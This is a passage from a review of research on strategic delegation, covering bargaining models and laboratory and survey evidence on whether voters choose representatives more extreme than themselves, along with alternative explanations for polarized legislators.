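Patty and Penn (2019) consider voters who care how their representative will vote on proposals made by others. Suppose a voter at 7 expects three votes: between policies at 3 and 6, 4 and 7, and 4 and 8. She prefers the higher option each time, as would a representative at 9. A representative at 5 is as close to her as the one at 9, but would choose 4 in the second and third votes. The voter therefore prefers the extremist to the moderate, although a representative at 7 would serve her equally well.

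In *Representation in Collective Policymaking*, Gibbs and Judd (2025) reach the opposite conclusion by letting proposals depend on who is in the legislature. In their model, a randomly chosen member proposes a policy, and if a majority rejects it, bargaining continues. The median member accepts a proposal only if it is at least as good as waiting for another. If voters elect someone close to the median, the median member can expect better proposals later and will turn down more extreme ones now. Extremists on both sides then have to moderate their proposals.

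Gibbs and Judd find that voters may gain from a representative closer to the median than they are, but never strictly prefer one who is more extreme. Suppose the median member is fixed at 5, extremists on the two sides are equally likely to propose and together make half of all proposals, and each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by a tenth. The best representative for a voter at 7 is then at 6.1. Her best representative becomes more moderate as extremists make proposals more often.

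Bos and Judd use a similar bargaining model but find that each voter's ideal representative shares the voter's position. In the following example, four players are equally likely to propose an agreement: the elected member, a veto player at 5, and extremists at 0 and 10. To the veto player, an agreement is worth 11 minus its distance from 5, failing to agree is worth 0, and each round of delay reduces an agreement's value by a tenth.

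| Elected member's position | Policies the extremists can pass | Average distance between policy and a voter at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 and 7.4 | 1.95 |
| 7 | 2.2 and 7.8 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 1.8 and 8.2 | 2.36 |

The voter does best with a member at 7, but one at 6 is almost as good and one at 8 is much worse. An extreme member helps the extremists on both sides, because the veto player can expect to gain less from further bargaining.

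The two models differ on the ideal representative mainly because they measure voters' losses differently. Gibbs and Judd use the square of the distance between policy and the voter's ideal, so a representative slightly more moderate than she is hurts her very little, while curbing extreme proposals helps her a lot. Bos and Judd use the distance itself, so the first step away from her position hurts her as much as any other. They also limit how often extremists can propose. If extremists proposed often enough, she would prefer a more moderate representative in their model too.

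*Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections* (Klumpp, 2010) models a legislature that considers only one proposal. Voters may elect someone closer to the status quo than themselves to guard against an extreme proposal. The paper shows that policy can therefore move to the left even when every voter's ideal policy moves to the right, if districts also become more divided and voters take more care to guard against each other.

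When the status quo is extreme, a voter may do better with a representative who is closer to it, and so more extreme, than she is. Suppose policy is at 9, the voter is at 6, and a proposer who wants to move policy to 0 needs the consent of her representative. A representative who shares her views will accept anything from 3 upwards, because 3 is as far from 6 as 9 is, so the proposer gets 3. A representative at 7.5 will accept nothing below 6, so policy moves to 6, where the voter wants it. Gibbs and Judd cite a 2017 model by Kang in which voters may likewise prefer a more extreme representative who can block a proposal that needs a large majority.

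These models differ mainly in whether other politicians change their proposals in response to whom voters elect. Kedar's voters assume that other parties will keep their positions, and Patty and Penn's voters take the proposals as given, so neither group has to worry that electing an extremist will make other politicians' proposals worse. In the bargaining models, proposers adjust to what the member whose vote they need will accept. Voters then want a representative who either is that member and is hard to satisfy, or makes that member harder to satisfy.

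This can reverse the result of the opening example, in which voters at 4 and 6 sent delegates to opposite ends of the scale. When Gibbs and Judd let two opposing principals choose representatives at the same time, both choose someone closer to the median than they are.

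## Laboratory tests: whom do people choose to bargain for them?

Researchers can rarely tell from election results whether voters chose a tough representative to influence others or simply because they liked her. In a laboratory, they can control what each side knows and what each outcome pays, then watch whom people choose. Several experiments have tested whether a delegate changes the bargain, but fewer have tested whether people want a delegate tougher than themselves.

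### What changes when a delegate bargains

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. Schelling's argument about commitment does not explain this, because a proposer's offer is already final. Huck and colleagues suggest that adding a third player makes the game seem more competitive, which brings behaviour closer to what theory predicts. Responders may also blame a proposer less for a low offer that someone else made. Researchers have explored this possibility in experiments on moral distance.

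Responders in the same study did worse when they used a hidden delegate, so delegation can help or harm a bargainer even when nobody has chosen the delegate for being tough.

Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found the opposite for proposers in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*. Their principals hired agents who competed for the work. Responders received significantly higher offers when principals had to use an agent than when principals made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues conclude that the effect of delegation can depend on how much power responders have to reject an offer and on how principals pay their agents. For instance, an agent who earns nothing if the responder refuses has a good reason to offer more of the principal's money.

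Delegates can also waste money that the two sides could have shared. People who bargain face to face in the laboratory usually find an efficient deal, but real negotiations often break down. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) argue that the difference arises because real negotiators are usually agents. In their experiment, outcomes were substantially less efficient when agents did the bargaining. This fits the earlier split of 100, in which two delegates with high floors could fail to agree where their principals would have succeeded.

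But when Croson and Mnookin tested Gilson and Mnookin's idea about cooperative lawyers, they found that principals who could choose cooperative agents under clear rules sustained more cooperation than they could on their own.

### Delegates who become tougher in office

People may bargain harder simply because they are acting for others. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues tested this in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), using a simplified version of climate talks. In each of 15 groups, 18 students formed six "countries" of three, and one member of each country made its decisions. Each country had €120, and its representative could pay some of this into a common account over ten rounds. If the account reached €360, or €60 per country, the members of each country shared whatever money their country had left. If the account fell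 short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing that money.

A computer chose the first representatives at random. They contributed significantly less, relative to the target, than students in groups of six who played the same game for themselves. Only 5 of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target in the first game, compared with 9 of the 15 groups without them. Since voters had not yet chosen anyone, the difference must come from the role itself. Milinski and colleagues think that being responsible for others, and watched by them, makes people more competitive.

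In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) varied how closely teammates watched their delegates. The experiment involved 224 students in Korea. Four players or teams each had 120 laboratory dollars, and together they had to contribute about 240 to avoid a likely loss. Some students played alone, while others formed teams of three and elected a delegate after a practice round. When delegates decided in a separate room, the four teams together contributed about 17 dollars less than four individuals did, a difference that could have been due to chance. When teammates sat behind their delegates and sent them suggestions, the teams contributed about 51 dollars less than the individuals, and this difference was statistically significant.

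The delegates mostly followed whichever teammate wanted to give less. At least one teammate suggested giving nothing in 93 of 192 decisions, and in 63 of those the delegate gave nothing. The teams elected their delegates in the same way whether or not teammates would be watching, and İriş and colleagues think strategic delegation is unlikely to explain their results. They suggest instead that delegates feared wasting their teammates' money, especially after a teammate had advised them not to spend it.

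An influential minority can have a similar effect. In Aaldering and De Dreu (2012), *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, representatives heard from the people they represented and then negotiated over several issues, with room for both sides to gain. Representatives of mostly dovish groups reached better joint deals than those of mostly hawkish groups, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. If these hawks had high status, the deals were as poor as under a hawkish majority.

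A delegate may therefore act tougher than most voters would like, even if those voters elected someone who shared their views. To find out whether voters want a tough delegate, researchers have to look at whom voters choose.

### Owners who avoided aggressive managers

Huck and colleagues had 72 students play the owners and managers of competing firms for 15 simulated years. At the start of each year, each owner publicly gave the manager one of two contracts. One rewarded only profit, and the other added the sales bonus that theory recommends. The managers then chose how much to produce. The researchers paid owners only for profit, so an owner who added the bonus was choosing a manager whose aims differed from the owner's.

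In theory, every owner should have added the bonus, but owners did so in 18 per cent of cases when they faced the same rival throughout and in 16 per cent when they met a new rival each year. In both versions, managers set output four times a year. In a third version, with new rivals and only one output decision a year, the share was 27 per cent.

The table shows why they were right to avoid it. It gives an owner's average profit for each combination of contracts.

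| Owner's contract and rival's contract | Theory | Same rival | New rival, four decisions a year | New rival, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only, against profit only | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Bonus, against profit only | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Profit only, against bonus | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Bonus, against bonus | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

The bonus was predicted to raise an owner's profits against either contract, but it lowered them against both. A manager without a bonus should have cut output to 16 when facing a manager with one, but these managers produced between 20.6 and 23.0 on average. Managers with the bonus produced less than the predicted 28, but still too much given how much their rivals produced. Huck and colleagues see the high output of managers without a bonus as punishment for aggression, perhaps because people dislike earning less than a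 rival. The owners seem to have learned from it. In the version with new rivals and four decisions a year, none of the 12 owners added the bonus in the last five years.

These owners may still have been thinking strategically, since their opponents did not give way. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the theory's prediction of how rivals respond than on the idea that people would choose a hawk who could win them a better deal. Huck and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with firms that have different costs. Unequal profits would then be unavoidable, so managers might be less inclined to punish a rival for earning more.

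### Voters who re-elected selfish representatives

In the climate game of Milinski and colleagues, opponents often gave way. If one representative pays €40 instead of the fair share of €60, the other five can still reach the target by paying €64 each, which leaves each of their countries with €56. If they all paid nothing, each country would have only a one-in-ten chance of keeping its €120, worth €12 on average. They therefore do better to make up the shortfall, even though the selfish country keeps €80. Milinski and colleagues call this extortion. By the third game, the fair representatives made up the whole shortfall in 10 of the 15 groups.

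Voters therefore had a strategic reason to choose someone selfish. After the first game, the representatives they re-elected had contributed significantly less than those they voted out. This difference was no longer significant after the second game, but by then candidates who promised to be selfish were winning significantly more often than expected from their share of the candidates. In 34 of the 42 cases in which voters re-elected a selfish representative, that representative stayed selfish.

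Before each vote, most of the students wrote a pledge about what they would do if elected. The researchers classed a pledge as selfish if the student promised to give less than the others or less than a fair share. The table shows how people voted. The rows do not add up to 100 per cent because the researchers could not classify some candidates.

| Voter's own pledge | Votes for selfish candidates | Votes for fair candidates |
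|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 71.3% | 10.1% |
| Fair | 14.6% | 78.9% |

Voters seem to have chosen sincerely. If fair voters had wanted a selfish representative to put pressure on other countries, many of them should have voted for one. But they gave only 14.6 per cent of their votes to selfish candidates, not much more than the 10.1 per cent that selfish voters gave to fair candidates.

But this reading of the figures has two problems. First, voters chose from three pledges that included their own, and someone who votes for herself always matches her own type. Second, a pledge describes how a student would act as a representative, not how she would play for herself. Someone who would pay a fair share of her own money might promise to be selfish on her country's behalf. She would then want a representative tougher than herself, but her vote would appear in the table as sincere.

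### Voters who preferred generous delegates

In *Providing global public goods*, Kocher, Tan and Yu (2014) measured how cooperative people were before they could elect delegates. They put nine students into three groups of three and gave each student 20 points a round. The researchers multiplied all contributions to a common fund by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the nine. A group got back only half a point for every point it contributed, but the nine together would earn the most if everyone contributed everything. In the version with elections, each group elected a delegate every three rounds, and the delegate decided how much each member had to contribute.

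Voters in the first election could see how much each member had given, on average, in eight earlier rounds without delegates. The most generous member won in 19 of 24 groups and the least generous in only 2. About 64 per cent of voters ranked themselves first. Even so, the 24 most generous members received 40 of the 72 first-place rankings, so at least 16 voters preferred a more dovish delegate, one who had given more than they had.

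Groups may have chosen generous delegates because they wanted someone loyal. A delegate could make the other two members of her group pay everything while she paid nothing, and a generous member was less likely to do this. The choice may also have been strategic. Delegates tended to raise their group's contributions when it had given less than the average and lower them when it had given more. If groups match each other in this way, a generous delegate can encourage other groups to give, just as a firm that raises its price can lead its rival to do the same.

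Voters became less tolerant of generosity once they saw the results. The more a delegate's group had given compared with the others, the less likely its members were to re-elect her. They also punished delegates who made the other two members contribute more than the delegate did. In 85 per cent of decisions, delegates treated all three members equally. Contributions fell over time from about 60 per cent of the students' points to about 35 per cent. They still averaged 48 per cent overall, compared with less than 10 per cent in groups without delegates.

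In the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, groups of nine elected a leader and faced no rival group. In the first election, 42 per cent of participants voted for themselves. Among the rest, 48 per cent voted for the member who had earlier given the most and 12 per cent for the one who had given the least. The most generous member won in 10 of 16 groups.

The choice mattered because the least generous members made poor leaders. When in charge, they required everyone to contribute fully in only 17 per cent of decisions, compared with 78 per cent for the most generous members. Voters re-elected 93 per cent of leaders who had everyone contribute fully, but only 30 per cent of those who made everyone else contribute but gave nothing themselves. Because voters had no opponent to influence, they did not need a tough negotiator, only a leader who would not exploit them.

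Generous candidates won more often in the experiment by Kocher and colleagues than in this one, in 79 per cent of groups compared with 63 per cent. If rivals made people want selfish delegates, generous candidates should have won less often there. But this is a weak test, because the most generous member was one of three candidates in one experiment and one of nine in the other.

### Choosing someone closer to the other side

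Some people think a negotiator who resembles the opponents will be more persuasive. Teixeira, Demoulin and Yzerbyt (2011), in *Choosing the best means to an end*, asked 59 students to rate three possible negotiators for group A in talks with group B. The candidates agreed 100, 80 or 60 per cent with group A's position. To make some students think about material gain before the ratings, the researchers asked them how well each candidate could influence the other side. They asked other students how well each would defend the group's values and image. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

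| Candidate's agreement with own group | Material gain | No questions | Values and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.94 |
| 80% | 4.48 | 4.95 | 6.06 |
| 60% | 6.00 | 5.90 | 5.67 |

Students who were thinking about material gain strongly preferred the candidate closest to the opponents, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Schelling's argument. The hardliner became more popular when students thought about values and image, but still came last.

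In a second experiment, 47 psychology students rated candidates to represent them in talks with engineering students about a joint ski trip. When the talks were about rooms, drinks and the use of a party room, they rated a psychology student who resembled an engineer 6.96 out of 9 on average, and a typical psychology student 5.12. When the talks were about the trip's logo, journal and poster, they rated the two candidates about equally.

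Neither experiment included any actual bargaining, so the students had nothing to lose if the other side took advantage of their negotiator. In the first, they belonged to neither group and had no position of their own to compare with the candidates'. In the second, the engineer-like candidate came across as organised, rational and hardworking, qualities the students may have wanted in a negotiator whatever the other side was like. Still, the results show that people don't automatically consider the toughest candidate the best bargainer.

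### How to measure the gap

Few experiments can show how far a chosen delegate's preferences lie from the chooser's own. Huck and colleagues knew what the participants who played owners wanted because they paid them for achieving it, but these owners chose between contracts, not people. Two other teams, Kocher and colleagues and Hamman and colleagues, measured everyone's generosity before the elections, but their election results mainly show which kinds of candidate won. Neither team asked the same voters to choose both with and without an opponent who could react.

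*Delegation and Endowment Heterogeneity in a Threshold Public Goods Game* (Xie and Zhang, 2026) compares elected delegates with randomly chosen ones. Four teams of three, with either equal or unequal amounts of money, contribute to a common good. Xie and Zhang registered the experiment in March 2026 and planned to recruit 200 to 250 participants, but the registration gives no results. If elected delegates contribute less than random ones, that would suggest voters select for toughness, though competing for votes could also change how candidates behave. As in the climate game, candidates pledge what they would contribute if elected, which may differ from what they would contribute on their own behalf.

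A more direct test could use the ultimatum game:

1. Each participant plays as a responder and privately states the smallest share of 100 she would accept. Suppose she says 30.
2. She then chooses a stranger to respond for her in a new game. The strangers have already stated their own smallest shares, which range from 0 to 90, without knowing that anyone would use the answers to choose a delegate. These answers are binding, and each stranger receives a fixed fee.
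3. She makes this choice under three different conditions, and the researchers carry out one of them at random.

She can choose someone with exactly the same limit as hers, but she cannot choose herself. The strangers have no reason to pretend to be tough, and a delegate cannot take any of her money. The table shows whom three kinds of participant would choose if each had a personal limit of 30. It assumes the strategic participant expects proposers to give up at most 60.

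| What the proposer knows | Sincere | Likes tough people | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the offer is already fixed | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| The delegate's limit | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| That there is a delegate, but not the limit | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Only the strategic participant changes her choice when the proposer can see the delegate's limit. The researchers would also have to ask each participant what offer she expected each delegate to receive. Otherwise, a strategic participant who expected proposers to resist toughness, as the managers did in Huck and colleagues' experiment, might choose 30 every time and look sincere.

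## Other reasons why representatives are more extreme than voters

Outside the laboratory, a representative may be more extreme than her voters even if they didn't consider how opponents would react. They may have had no moderate to vote for, or liked a candidate who took their side firmly. Sometimes she looks more extreme only because of how researchers measure her views.

### Who runs and who wins primaries

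Voters can choose only among the people who run. In *Want to reduce polarization in Congress?*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, the political scientist Andrew Hall argues that American moderates are increasingly unwilling to run. He estimates candidates' positions from who donates to them. He calculates that if voters had elected the most moderate candidate in every House race over several decades, polarization between the parties in the House would still have risen 80 per cent as much as it did.

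Hall argues that extremists are more likely to run because they have more to lose by staying out. Suppose a politician at 2 on an ideological scale from 0 to 10 will win a seat unless someone challenges him, and any challenger expects an even chance of beating him. A citizen at 5 would move the seat 3 points closer to her own views by winning, so running is worth 1.5 points to her on average. A citizen at 9 would move it 7 points closer to hers, so running is worth 3.5. If campaigning is as unpleasant as losing 2 points, only the citizen at 9 runs. A median voter at 6 then elects her, because 9 is closer to 6 than 2 is. The voter has chosen sincerely but would have preferred the citizen at 5.

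Running for Congress has also become less attractive. Parties tell candidates to spend four hours or more a day raising money, and congressional pay has fallen by 35 per cent in real terms since its peak in 1969. Hall, citing Thomsen's *Opting Out of Congress* (2017), adds that party leaders now control most major legislation, which leaves moderate members less chance to shape it. When states raised their legislators' pay, the pool of candidates became less polarized, as Hall would expect.

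Primaries may narrow the choice further. In a closed primary, only registered party members can vote, and they tend to hold stronger views than the rest of the district. They may choose a nominee who shares their views and is therefore more extreme than the district's median voter. Gerber and Morton tested this in *Primary Election Systems and Representation* (1998), using House members elected between 1982 and 1990. They measured each member's voting record on a liberal–conservative scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with the district's vote in presidential elections. For each other type of primary, the table shows how much more moderate members were than similar members from states with closed primaries.

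| Type of primary | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-closed: independents or new voters can take part | 6.7 points | 9.1 points |
| Open: voters can choose a party on the day | 3.0 points | −3.0 points |
| Blanket or nonpartisan: voters can choose among all parties' candidates | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |

Republicans from states with open primaries were more extreme than those from states with closed ones, which does not fit the theory. When Gerber and Morton used another measure of members' positions, the overall pattern was similar but only one type of primary had a statistically significant effect.

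Later studies also reached conflicting results. Grose (2020), in *Reducing Legislative Polarization*, found that legislators became less extreme under the top-two primary, in which all candidates compete together and the two with the most votes advance. But Fowler and Fu (2026), in *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, cite research from 2014 that found little difference between open and closed primaries. They also cite evidence that members of Congress became, if anything, less extreme when states replaced party conventions with primaries.

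Fowler and Fu tested whether fear of a primary challenge makes sitting members vote in a more extreme way. States hold their primaries at different times between March and September, so some members secure their nomination months before others. Using about 8 million votes in Congress from 1995 to 2022, Fowler and Fu compared members of the same party who voted on the same bills, some before their primaries and some after. Members became only slightly more moderate after their primaries. If they always voted as if they had just won a primary, the gap between the parties would be about 1 per cent smaller. This estimate does not measure the effect of abolishing primaries, because members may still worry about the next one. It also does not measure how primaries affect who gets elected.

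Hall told Sides (2019) that moderates do much better than extremists in general elections, which suggests that voters in those elections don't want extremists. He compared nominees from primaries in which a moderate and an extremist were almost tied, so chance largely decided which of them won. One reason for the moderates' advantage is that an extremist brings out more of the other party's voters than of her own.

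Moderate candidates' advantage in general elections has shrunk. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews a study of state legislatures by Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall, which found that parties did 2 to 5 percentage points worse when they narrowly nominated an extremist. Candidates' positions had half as much effect in 2020 as in 2000. Extreme candidates did better in primaries throughout this period.

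The success of moderates suggests that voters don't want representatives much more extreme than themselves, but they may still want slightly more extreme ones for strategic reasons. For example, a voter at 5.5 who wanted a delegate at 6.5 would still prefer a candidate at 7 to one at 9.

### Voters who like firm candidates

*Directional voting* would make voters favour candidates more extreme than themselves even if moderate ones were available. In this theory, which Rabinowitz and Macdonald proposed in 1989, most people have only a rough sense of which side of an issue they are on and how strongly they feel, so they prefer candidates who take their side firmly.

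On a scale from 0 to 10 with a neutral point of 5, a voter at *v* gives a candidate at *p* a score of

(*v* − 5)(*p* − 5).

A voter at 6 gives a candidate at 6 a score of 1 and a candidate at 8 a score of 3. A voter at 4 would give the same candidates −1 and −3. Rabinowitz and Macdonald add that voters penalise candidates who seem unacceptably extreme. Without this penalty, the voter at 6 would always like a candidate at 10 best.

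Good Authority describes evidence that fits this theory. Cutler, Hassell and Reuning used surveys of more than 250,000 people between 2010 and 2022 to study how voters saw House candidates. People were more likely to turn out and vote for their own party's candidate if they thought the candidate was more extreme. Independents were also more likely to support candidates they saw as more extreme. However, people who follow politics closely may be more likely to vote and to notice differences between the parties. Voters may also have been reacting to something else about these candidates, such as how well known they were.

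Voters may also engage in *expressive voting*, which means voting for whoever they enjoy supporting, because a single vote is very unlikely to decide a large election. Suppose a hawk's victory would cost a voter $1,000 and her vote has a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the election. Voting for the hawk then costs her one cent on average. She may do so if it makes her feel even slightly prouder of her group, although she would choose the dove if the decision were hers alone. Hamlin and Jennings (2007) apply this idea to groups in conflict, whose members may back the leader who best embodies the group.

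Such voters may choose a hawk without expecting her to win any concessions. In Teixeira and colleagues' study, students also liked a hardline negotiator better when they were thinking about their group's values and image. The same motive could explain some support for Northern Ireland's tribune parties, which voters may see as champions of their community even when there is nothing to negotiate.

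Grossmann (2025), in *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*, interviews the political scientist Mia Costa, who finds that Americans mostly don't like or reward divisive attacks. Politicians who make them get more attention and donations, but those who avoid them do better in elections. This is evidence against the idea that voters enjoy insults to the other side, though they could still enjoy voting for someone who represents their own side with conviction.

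### Politicians who only look extreme

A politician can look more extreme than her voters because she does what most of them want. Ahler and Broockman, in *The Delegate Paradox*, illustrate this with five survey respondents from the California district that Adam Schiff represented in 2009. They were the five closest to the middle of the district's respondents on a left–right scale. The table shows which of five liberal bills each of them supported.

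| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's health insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Economic stimulus | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clean energy | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obamacare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each voter took the liberal side on three or four of the five bills. Schiff voted for all five, so he looks more extreme than any of them. But he sided with the majority of these voters every time and agreed with 18 of the 25 opinions in the table. A representative who opposed the stimulus would have looked more moderate but agreed with only 17.

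Ahler and Broockman repeated this comparison for the whole House, using nearly 240,000 survey responses from six years. If every member had voted with the majority in their district on every bill, Congress would still have looked much more polarized than the public. Actual members were even more polarized, especially Republicans. Democrats voted with their district's majority 69 per cent of the time and Republicans 52 per cent. Measurement can therefore explain only part of the gap.

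Voters also seem to care more about particular issues than about a candidate's overall position. Ahler and Broockman asked 132 people for their views on 27 issues and, two months later, asked them to choose between two politicians. One agreed with the respondent on all four issues shown but looked ideologically distant, while the other disagreed on all four but looked ideologically close. About 67 per cent chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues. Prompting other respondents to think about ideology, or showing them where the politicians stood on a left–right scale, made little difference.

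These choices were unusually stark, since few real moderates disagree with a moderate voter on everything. The questions also allowed only two answers, so they showed which side people were on but not how far they wanted policy to go. A directional voter would also have chosen the politician who took her side on all four issues.

The paradox depends on how evenly a district's voters are divided. In Schiff's district, a majority leaned the same way on every bill. If voters were more evenly divided, the majority would be liberal on some bills and conservative on others, and a representative who followed it would look moderate. *What Would Delegates Do?* (2019) confirms that following the majority makes a representative look far more extreme than the median voter if the constituency leans left or right, but not if it is closely split. The paradox therefore cannot explain why members from competitive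 districts are out of line with their voters.

The same study finds that politicians who followed the majority of their own party's voters on each issue would be just as extreme as real legislators. Candidates might therefore win a primary by agreeing with most party members on each issue, yet score as more extreme than most of those members because few of them are as consistently liberal or conservative.

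Most models of strategic delegation put voters and representatives on a single line, where a gap between the two has a clear meaning that it lacks on a left–right scale built from many issues. Schiff's constituents could have wanted him to vote exactly as he did even if nobody in Congress had reacted to his views.

### Voters who want a strong leader

American voters may also elect presidents more hawkish than themselves because they want someone strong. Friedman, in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, argues that voters treat hawkish positions as a sign of strength, which he defines as promoting the national interest vigorously and not backing down when adversaries challenge it. Voters cannot know which crises a president will face, so they judge a candidate's character as well as their plans. A candidate can therefore gain votes by promising a hawkish policy that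 most voters oppose.

Suppose a voter wants to keep the defence budget as it is. One candidate agrees with her, while another promises a large increase. She dislikes the increase, but the promise convinces her that the second candidate would handle a crisis better, and she cares more about that. She votes for the hawk and gets a bigger defence budget than she wanted. If the other candidate had found a different way to look strong, she might have had both a president she trusted in a crisis and the budget she wanted.

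Friedman tested the link between hawkishness and strength in a survey of 1,000 Americans in spring 2021. Each respondent rated two imaginary presidential candidates, one at a time. Each candidate took five positions drawn at random from a list of 52, such as keeping troops in Afghanistan or cutting military spending. Respondents said how much they agreed with the candidate's positions, how likely the candidate was to promote American interests vigorously, and how likely the candidate was to back down when challenged.

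In Friedman's experiment, each extra hawkish position raised a candidate's rating for strength by 0.08 points on a four-point scale. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than those with five dovish ones, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. But respondents agreed with hawkish and dovish candidates about equally. On all 26 issues, the hawkish position made candidates look stronger, whether or not respondents liked it. Black respondents were the only group Friedman examined who did not consistently see hawks as stronger, but they made up just 13 per cent of the sample.

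To see whether strength wins votes, Friedman used surveys of 8,480 people from the presidential elections of 1980 to 2008. In every election except 1980, the median respondent wanted defence spending to stay the same. In 1980, she wanted a slight increase. Respondents rated the candidate they thought would spend more on defence 0.34 points higher for strength on a four-point scale. They were also more likely to vote for that candidate, even after Friedman accounted for their party, their ideology and which candidate's defence policy was closer to what they wanted.

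Friedman estimates that perceived strength explains 49 per cent of this advantage, although the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to all. His estimates for six other qualities, including knowledge, morality and compassion, were 7 per cent or less. But the effect on a candidate's image was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived difference between the candidates on defence was associated with a difference of 0.07 points in perceived strength, compared with 0.51 points for party loyalty. Survey respondents may also see a candidate as strong because they already support him, so the experiment is better evidence that hawkish positions make candidates seem strong.

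Candidates have deliberately taken hawkish positions to improve their image. In 1960, only 22 per cent of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence, yet John F. Kennedy made a military build-up central to his foreign policy platform. Campaign documents found by Friedman show that he did so because his advisers worried that voters would think Richard Nixon more experienced and tougher on communism. One adviser, Ithiel de Sola Pool, wrote that Kennedy's main aim on foreign affairs should be "to enhance his image by demonstrating his knowledge and competence". Nixon could not easily match the promise of higher spending, because he was vice president to Dwight Eisenhower, who had long tried to hold the defence budget down.

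In *The Commander-in-Chief Test* (2023), Friedman extends the argument to cases ranging from the Vietnam War to the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan. He thinks public opinion is partly responsible when American foreign policy is more militaristic than the public wants, because voters put a president's personal qualities ahead of agreement on policy. People often blame elites and special interests for this gap.

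This explanation overlaps with strategic delegation. Friedman says voters have good reason to want a strong president, since adversaries may take advantage of one who tends to back down. Voters who think this way care how foreign governments will react, as citizens do in Jackson and Morelli's model. But many voters may think strong people make better decisions, or value strength in itself. Friedman asked respondents how strong each candidate seemed but not why they wanted strength, so the experiment cannot distinguish these motives.

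International threats seem to make toughness more attractive. In December 2023, researchers asked 2,611 Americans about an imaginary presidential candidate from their own party. Some read that he would bypass Congress and restrict critical media, others that he would work with Congress and respect the media. Respondents saw the undemocratic candidate as much more aggressive and intimidating. They then read about either peace or a growing conflict with Russia or China. Those who read about peace preferred the democratic candidate by a wide margin, and those who read about conflict preferred him by a smaller one. Republicans who read about conflict had no preference.

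Voters may want an intimidating candidate to frighten the enemy, which would be strategic. But they may also think that such a leader is better at making their own side work together. A threat from abroad makes both qualities more useful, so the experiment does not show which one voters wanted.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen to the gap between voters and their representative if only her situation changed. The table covers cases in which she is more extreme than her voters. In the third column, secret bargaining means that opponents cannot find out what she wants, but her voters can.

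| Why the representative is more extreme | She decides policy alone | Bargaining is secret | More parties share power | Voters learn that toughness wins concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic delegation | Gap disappears | Gap mostly disappears | Depends on whether the others give way | Gap grows |
| Compensational voting | Gap disappears | No change | Gap grows | No change |
| Few moderates run or win primaries | No change | No change | No change, unless more moderates decide not to run | No change |
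| Directional voting | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Expressive voting | No change | No change | No change | Little change |
| Desire for a strong leader | No change | No change | Gap shrinks if her character matters less | Gap may grow |
| Measurement | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Secrecy is the clearest test of strategic delegation, because it should make little difference under the other explanations. None of the election studies described here tested its effect. Telling voters about leverage is a weaker test, since it could also persuade people who want a strong leader that strength matters more than they thought. Researchers could combine the two by adapting Friedman's experiment, telling all respondents that tough presidents win concessions but only half of them that foreign governments will know the candidate's views before talks begin. If hawks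 gained support only in that half, respondents would be choosing strategically.

Kedar's comparison of countries addresses power-sharing and could distinguish compensational from directional voting, but its results depended on how she measured parties' positions. Milinski and colleagues' laboratory elections come closer to testing whether voters choose representatives strategically, because opponents could react to a selfish representative. Even in these elections, most voters chose someone whose pledge resembled their own.

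Other studies better separate the rival explanations. Fowler and Fu's results make it unlikely that fear of the next primary causes much of the polarization in Congress. Hall's simulation suggests that the supply of candidates matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain who chooses to run. If moderates stayed out because they expected voters to reject them, voters' tastes would still be partly responsible. The success of moderates who do run makes it less likely that they stay out for this reason.

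Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* avoids the measurement problem by comparing legislators' and voters' choices on the same law. In some American states, citizens can force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka matched 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 such laws with the referendum results in their districts. Legislators voted with the majority of their constituents 66 per cent of the time. The rate is probably higher for ordinary laws, since people are more likely to challenge laws they dislike.

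These disagreements exist whatever scale researchers use, but they do not show that the legislators were more extreme than their voters. When their ideology conflicted with what their district wanted, legislators followed their ideology 72 per cent of the time. Legislators in competitive districts were no more likely to vote with their constituents than those in safe ones. Voters who want different decisions may therefore have to elect someone with different views, whether they vote sincerely or strategically.

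## Does acting through an agent or a machine make people more selfish?

Someone who acts through a delegate may behave differently even if she has no opponent to influence. She may feel less responsible for harm that someone else carries out, or expect other people to blame her less. This effect, known as *moral distance*, tends to make people more selfish. But delegating can also make her plan ahead and stick to the plan, because she gives instructions before she knows what others will do and may be unable to change them in a moment of anger or temptation. This can make people more or less selfish, depending on what they are planning for.

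### Letting someone else do the harm

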